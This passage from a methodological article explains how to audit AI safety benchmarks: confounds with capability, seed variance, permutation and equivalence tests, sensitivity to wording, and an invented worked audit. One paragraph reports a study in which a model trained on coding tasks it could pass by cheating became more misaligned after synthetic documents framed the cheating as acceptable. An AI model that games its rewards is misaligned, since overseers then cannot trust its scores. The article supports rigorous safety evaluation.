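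Their second test compared developers. If one attribute explains every response, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model of equal ability should be equally likely to pass any given item. Thirteen items failed this test when the researchers matched models on a single overall ability, but only one failed when they matched separately on the three abilities. Many of the apparent differences probably arose because the single score mixed unlike items. But separate ability estimates can also hide real differences between developers, and the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones.

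Stewart and colleagues conclude that the HarmBench score in HELM Safety does not measure a single attribute of harmful refusal. Their conclusion applies to HELM's scoring, which uses two language models as judges, and might not hold for scores from HarmBench's original classifier.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 61 configurations of 16 models on MultiJail, which covers 18 kinds of harm in ten languages. To treat safety as one attribute, they required the largest dimension of difference between configurations to be 3 times the size of the second, and it was 7.37 times the size. On a second dataset the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

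The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one dimension can dominate while others still improve predictions. HarmBench's direct and contextual abilities were also closely related, so an auditor could reasonably treat them as one broad tendency to refuse, as long as the audit reports the copyright results separately.

### When capability makes a model safer

A high correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is flawed, because capability may cause some kinds of safety. For example, a model has to understand a technical document to notice a dangerous request buried in it. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. Even a perfect test of these kinds of safety would correlate with capability. It would be valid under Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition as long as differences in safety produced the differences in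 score.

Ren and colleagues reply that a property of this kind will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that larger models will still have. This is a good argument about research priorities, but it does not show that the benchmark is invalid. Their other reply, which matters more to an auditor, is that capability can increase the overall risk even if it makes models safer in one respect, as the correlation of −0.88 for dangerous biological knowledge suggests. A better score on the first kind of test is therefore weak support for a general claim that a model is safer.

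Sometimes a better formula can separate a safety property from capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, for example. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. If one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

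A low correlation doesn't prove quality either, since random scores would have one too. In agent benchmarks, two effects may also cancel out, because more capable agents may be better both at recognising harm and at completing harmful tasks if they try. WASP, a test of attacks on web agents, described much of the observed safety as "security by incompetence".

### Why these correlations cannot explain one training run

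All these studies compare finished models, which differ in size, data, developer and safety training at the same time. The relationship between capability and safety may be quite different within a single training run, which changes one model.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models on knowledge and safety in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher knowledge scores went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47), but the correlation shrank to −0.03 after the averages for each model and each language were removed. A model that knew more than usual in one language was hardly any safer in that language. Wang and colleagues also found that the relationship between capability and safety was positive among some developers' models and negative among others'.

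Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score is misleading for comparing different models but may work well for comparing calibration methods on one model. Similarly, a benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with capability across models could still measure well what a particular training run changed.

To find out what happened in a run, an auditor has to measure capability in the same copies that received the safety test. Here are the three copies from the invented benchmark, with a knowledge score added.

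| Copy | Knowledge | Safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 60 | 62 |
| Trained with random reward | 60 | 78 |
| Trained with intended reward | 65 | 81 |

Suppose that, across 30 published models, each extra point of knowledge goes with two extra points of safety. That pattern would be a poor guide to this run. It would attribute 10 of the 19 safety points that the intended run gained to its 5-point rise in knowledge, but the random-reward copy gained 16 points with no rise in knowledge. If training itself affected both copies equally, knowledge and the intended reward can explain only the 3-point difference between them. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of the intended reward, the developers could train another copy with a reward for knowledge alone and see whether its safety score also reached 81.

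## Deciding whether the differences are large enough, with a worked audit

The comparisons so far have treated every score as exact. On the invented benchmark, one copy scored 81 after training with the intended reward, and another scored 78 after training with a random one. Repeating both runs with new random seeds might give 77 and 80, and the intended reward would then seem worse than the random one. An auditor needs to know how much the scores vary by chance before interpreting a gap of 3 points.

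### Why the training run is the unit

The claim "this reward makes the model safer" is about the effect of training with the reward, so each training run is one trial of the claim, however many requests the trained model then answers. Testing the trained model on 10,000 requests instead of 1,000 gives a more precise score for that model, but doesn't show how the next run would turn out.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data, repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed. They gave each copy the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, one copy of a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. A team that ran two identical methods once each could therefore see a 9-point difference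 between them.

Variation between runs is not always symmetrical. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three identical runs scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. The amount of variation also depends on which score is measured. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds and found that refusals of harmless XSTest requests differed by up to 8.0 points, while harmful responses differed by no more than 2.3 points. An auditor should therefore estimate the spread separately for each score and publish the result of every run.

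Several checkpoints from one run count as repeated measurements of that run, not as several runs, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them this way. The same applies to repeated responses from one trained model. One run can be enough for some claims. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single run for a measurement of speed repeated over many batches, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning.

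Results also vary with the starting model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 base models, made from 25 sets of training data with three seeds each, and gave each the same safety training with two different seeds, for 150 models in all. The training data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreaks, the original training run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. Five runs from one starting model can therefore support a claim about that model, but a claim about the reward in general needs several starting models.

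### The smallest p-value that a few runs can give

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the reward made no difference. When there are only a few runs, an auditor can calculate it exactly with a permutation test.

Suppose there are three runs in each arm, an arm being the set of runs that share a reward. If the reward makes no difference, the labels "intended" and "random" are interchangeable, and all C(6, 3) = 20 ways of splitting the six scores into two groups of three are equally likely. The strongest possible result is that all three intended runs beat all three random ones, which happens in only one split. A two-sided test allows for an effect in either direction, so it also counts the mirror image. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10. With n runs per arm, it is

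smallest p = 2 / C(2n, n)

| Runs per arm | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per arm, the smallest p-value a two-sided permutation test can give is 2/20, or 0.1, so no result can reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the arms are 40 points apart. With five runs per arm, the smallest is 2/252, or about 0.008.

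The arms do not have to be the same size. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that when the sizes differ, swapping the arms' labels no longer automatically gives a second split with the same gap. Three intended runs and five random ones give 56 splits, so the smallest p-value is 1/56 or 2/56, both below 0.05. Using fewer intended runs can save money when the intended reward needs an expensive judge. Phipson and Smyth also warn about software that samples splits at random and reports a p-value of zero, which is impossible because the observed split is always one of the possibilities. With 252 splits, a program can check them all.

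*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) uses this test. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. In one arm, they first gave the model synthetic documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The four runs in this arm had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The two ranges do not overlap, so the observed split is the most extreme of the C(9, 4) = 126 possible splits, which gives p = 1/126 ≈ 0.008. When the researchers left out one of their three evaluations, p rose to 0.016.

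The error bars in the paper's main figure come from pooling evaluation samples across runs. This can understate the variation between runs, so an appendix repeats the analysis with one score per run. The conclusion held, but readers can't tell that from the main figure.

Five runs per arm are enough to test one main score but not a long list of scores. A common correction for testing several scores divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of scores. With seven scores, the threshold falls to 0.007, which five runs per arm cannot reach. The auditor should therefore name the main score in advance.

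A p-value also does not measure the size of a gain. Two arms that are completely separated get p = 0.008 whether they are 1 point apart or 30. For the size, the auditor needs an interval:

reward-specific gain ± t × s × √(2/n)

Here s is the standard deviation between runs in the same arm, and t is 2.306 for a 95% interval with five runs per arm. If s is 3 points, the interval extends 2.306 × 3 × √0.4 = 4.4 points on either side of the measured gain. The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped variation, so the permutation test is better suited to runs that occasionally collapse.

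### Showing that a reward makes no useful difference

An interval that includes zero does not show that the intended reward was no better than a random one. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 3, a true gain of 4 points would fail to reach significance more than half the time. *Replication of null results* explains that a study's failure to find an effect is more ambiguous when the study was less likely to detect one.

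An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about. They then use one test to try to rule out a difference above the margin, and the other to try to rule out a difference below its negative. If both succeed at the 5% level, the two arms are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between the negative margin and the positive one.

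With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points, the 90% interval extends 3.5 points either side of the difference between the arms. Five runs therefore can't show equivalence within 3 points, even if both arms have exactly the same average. If the reward truly made no difference, a team would need about 18 runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points, and about 7 per arm for a margin of 5. Showing that a reward makes no difference can take more runs than showing that it works.

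The margin should depend on how the score will be used. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain mark its intensity on a line 100 mm long. They start to report feeling slightly better at a change of 9 mm, so researchers can treat smaller changes as unimportant. The developers of a safety reward might ask how many points of improvement would justify paying for its labels and judge.

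Researchers have to set the margin for a negligible difference before seeing the results, because once they know the interval, they can always pick a margin wide enough to contain it. In *PRISM* (2026), a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the researchers had examined their main results, and all five comparisons fell inside it. The paper labels the analysis exploratory and does not claim that a 7-point difference is too small to matter.

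Few published claims meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found none with a numerical margin declared in advance.

### Errors that extra runs do not remove

Every run in an audit usually uses the same requests, so any peculiarity in their wording affects all the scores. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) tested how much wording matters. The researchers gave five models 370 harmful requests in five versions each: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question.

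No version was the most dangerous for every model. The average rate of unsafe answers changed little between versions, but the results for individual requests changed much more. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests that got a safe answer in the original wording got an unsafe one in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the original requests, but to 27.8% in at least one version. Between 6% and 18% of harmless requests also went from answered to refused.

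Repeating the same question would not have revealed this. When Zhou and colleagues gave two of the models the original wording five times at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, no request changed from safe to unsafe. On average, testing one version found 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five versions, and testing three found 85%.

These percentages apply only to these five versions, three of which relied on the same Chinese translation software. The share of requests that fail in at least one version rises as researchers add versions, so it can be compared between two models only if both received the same set. Three wordings per request seem a reasonable compromise. The auditor should average their results within each run instead of counting them as extra runs.

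A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a verdict based on one response agreed with a verdict based on several in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, the way a computer groups requests can change a response. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), retesting unchanged models flipped 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts. Sampling more responses reduces this error but cannot replace more training runs.

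A starting score that is too low inflates the total gain, even if the developers repeat the training many times. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with scores for the same models from official releases or standardised tests. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting scores, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the properly tested starting model. The likely causes included the wrong answer format, faulty extraction of answers, unsuitable temperatures and tight limits on response length. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting answers raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6%.

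*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reports a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports about 64% from standardised tests. Starting from 64%, the total gain with correct rewards would be about 14 points instead of 29. The reward-specific gain would still be 7.7 points, but that would be more than half of the total gain instead of about a quarter.

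This recalculation may be too harsh, since better test settings might also have raised the trained models' scores. Finding out would require testing every copy the same way, but Chandak, Goel and Prabhu knew of no released copies. Safety scores are open to the same error. For example, an auditor who tests the starting model without its chat template may record fewer refusals than its users would see.

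### A worked audit

All the numbers in this audit are invented. A developer trains a chat model with a reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and claims that the reward makes the model safer. The benchmark contains 1,000 harmful requests, and the score is the percentage that the model refuses.

Before training, the team decides that the reward is worth keeping if it adds at least 5 points more than a random reward does. It sets an equivalence margin of 5 points, plans five runs per arm and agrees to use the last checkpoint from each run. The standard deviation between runs turns out to be 3 points in every arm.

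The starting model scores 62. The averages after training are 80 with the intended reward, 76 with the random reward and 75 with the negated reward. The individual runs are:

- Intended: 76, 79, 79, 83, 83
- Random: 73, 73, 77, 77, 80

The total gain is 18 points, but the reward-specific gain is 4, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 8.4. Of the 252 ways to split the ten scores, 22 produce a gap of at least 4 points in either direction, so p = 0.087 and the team cannot conclude that the reward helped. It also cannot conclude that the reward was useless, because the 90% interval, from 0.5 to 7.5, extends beyond the margin.

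Treating each response as a separate trial would have hidden this. Each arm has 5,000 responses, and an interval that assumed they were independent would run from 2.4 to 5.6. The reward would seem to have a clear effect, but the calculation leaves out the differences between training runs.

The team could train more copies, and about ten runs per arm would give it an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points. But all three rewards raised the score, and the earlier table of result patterns lists a faulty test as one explanation, so the auditor checks the benchmark first. A policy that always refuses scores 100. A simple classifier that sees only the opening words of each prompt can also identify 500 of the requests as harmful, because they share a stock role-play introduction.

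The auditor removes those 500 requests and writes a harmless partner of similar wording and length for each of the remaining 500. The new score is balanced accuracy. The team kept all the trained copies, so nobody has to retrain anything. The table shows the results in percent.

| | Start | Intended | Random | Negated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Guessable harmful requests refused | 80 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
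| Other harmful requests refused | 44 | 66 | 58 | 56 |
| Harmless requests answered | 72 | 72 | 60 | 44 |
| **Original score** (average of rows 1 and 2) | 62 | 80 | 76 | 75 |
| **Revised score** (average of rows 2 and 3) | 58 | 69 | 59 | 50 |

On the revised test, the intended runs score 65, 68, 68, 72 and 72, and the random ones score 56, 56, 60, 60 and 63. The reward-specific gain is 10 points. With the standard deviation still at 3, the interval is 5.6 to 14.4, and its lower end is just above the 5 points the team required. The two arms' scores no longer overlap, so p = 0.008.

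The original test understated this effect for two reasons. First, half of its requests were guessable, and all the trained copies refused 94% of them, so that half could not distinguish between the rewards. On the other harmful requests, the intended reward beat the random one by 8 points, but averaging that with the 0-point gap on the guessable requests reduced it to 4. Second, the test contained no harmless requests, where the gap was 12 points. The revised score averages the 8-point and 12-point gaps, which gives 10.

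Training with any of the rewards made the model more likely to refuse. With the random reward, it refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, but hardly improved at telling them apart (d′ rose from 0.43 to 0.46). With the intended reward, d′ rose to 1.00. The copies trained with the negated reward refused 56% of both kinds of request, so their d′ was 0. The original benchmark counted the general rise in refusals as safety and gave these copies nearly the same score as those trained with the random reward.

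On the revised test, the total gain fell from 18 points to 11, while the reward-specific gain rose from 4 to 10. The developer can now credit nearly all of the improvement to the reward. The model still helps with 34% of the harmful requests in the revised test, so the result supports keeping the reward more than it supports releasing the model.

An auditor who revised a test several times after a disappointing result and kept the version with the largest gap could find an effect where none existed. Here the auditor decided which requests to remove based only on their opening words, without looking at how the trained copies had answered them. Repeating the test on a second set of newly written pairs would make the result more convincing. The team should also recalculate the standard deviation on the revised test, since refusals of harmless requests may vary more between runs.

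### The order of checks by cost

The auditor in this example found the faults after 15 training runs but could have found them before the first, so an audit should start with the checks that take the least work.

| Check | Main cost | If it reveals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim, margin and checkpoint rule | Staff time | Settle them before training |
| Score constant policies | Running the scorer | Change the score or add harmless requests |
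| Hide part of each item | Training a small classifier | Remove or rewrite items |
| Retest the starting model with its proper prompt and three wordings | Model responses | Correct the starting score |
| Compare with capability and other safety tests | Responses from several models | Narrow the claim |
| Train with intended and random rewards | Ten training runs | Do not credit the reward |
| Train with negated or shuffled labels | Five runs for each control | Look for a general effect of training |
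| Remove one component at a time | Five runs for each component | Revise the explanation |

If each run takes about a day, as in the mathematics experiments described earlier, ten runs would occupy one machine for 10 days, and a negated arm would add 5 more days. A team that does not have that much machine time could use a smaller model, provided it limits the claim to that model. Repeating the intended run a few times before planning any ablations is also worthwhile, because if identical runs differ by 8 points, an ablation with one run per condition cannot detect an effect of 3 points.

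### When only finished models are available

Outside auditors often have only the model that a company released. They can still score constant policies, look for shortcuts, vary the wording and compare the model with others. If the starting model is public, they can test both models the same way and measure the total gain. They cannot measure the reward-specific gain, because no copy of the starting model has gone through the same training with a random reward.

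The claim should then be about the models themselves, such as "model A refuses more of these requests than model B". The request is a suitable unit for this claim because the claim doesn't extend to other training runs. The auditor should compare the two models request by request, since similar totals can hide many differences. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points in accuracy, although 17.66% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

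The number of requests needed to show that two such models are equivalent depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the requests and the margin is m, Singh's formula for an 80% chance of success is approximately:

requests needed = 6.18 × d / m²

With 10% disagreement, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,550 requests and a margin of 5 points about 250. These are minimums, because the formula assumes the models' true scores are equal.

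A released model is also weak evidence about the method that produced it. Chang and colleagues tested 91 jailbreak templates on each of their models. The same template was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs when they changed only the safety-training seed, but in 27% when they changed the seed of the original training run. A company that retrains its model from scratch should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if it uses the same data and reward.

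### A reporting template

A short table can hold everything a reader needs to check the result. This one is filled in for the worked audit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For this starting model, the reward adds at least 5 points more than a random reward |
| Fixed before training | 5-point margin, five runs per arm, last checkpoint |
| Test | 500 harmful requests with 500 harmless partners, scored by balanced accuracy |
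| Changes to the test | 500 guessable requests removed and harmless partners added after an undecided first result |
| Constant policies | Always refuse: 50. Always comply: 50 |
| Starting score | 58, with the same prompt and settings as the trained copies |
| Intended runs | 65, 68, 68, 72, 72 |
| Random runs | 56, 56, 60, 60, 63 |
| Negated runs | Average 50 |
| Reward-specific gain | 10 points (95% interval 5.6 to 14.4), p = 0.008 |
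| Harmful requests refused | Start 44%, intended 66%, random 58% |
| Harmless requests refused | Start 28%, intended 28%, random 40% |
| Wordings per request | One, so sensitivity to wording is unknown |
| First result | Reward-specific gain of 4 points (95% interval −0.4 to 8.4) |

The team should also release the verdict on every request from every run, with the same request numbers throughout, so that readers can compare runs request by request. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the result for each item but did not link the items across conditions, so it could not run a paired test on 5,000 items and had to rely on the averages of three runs.
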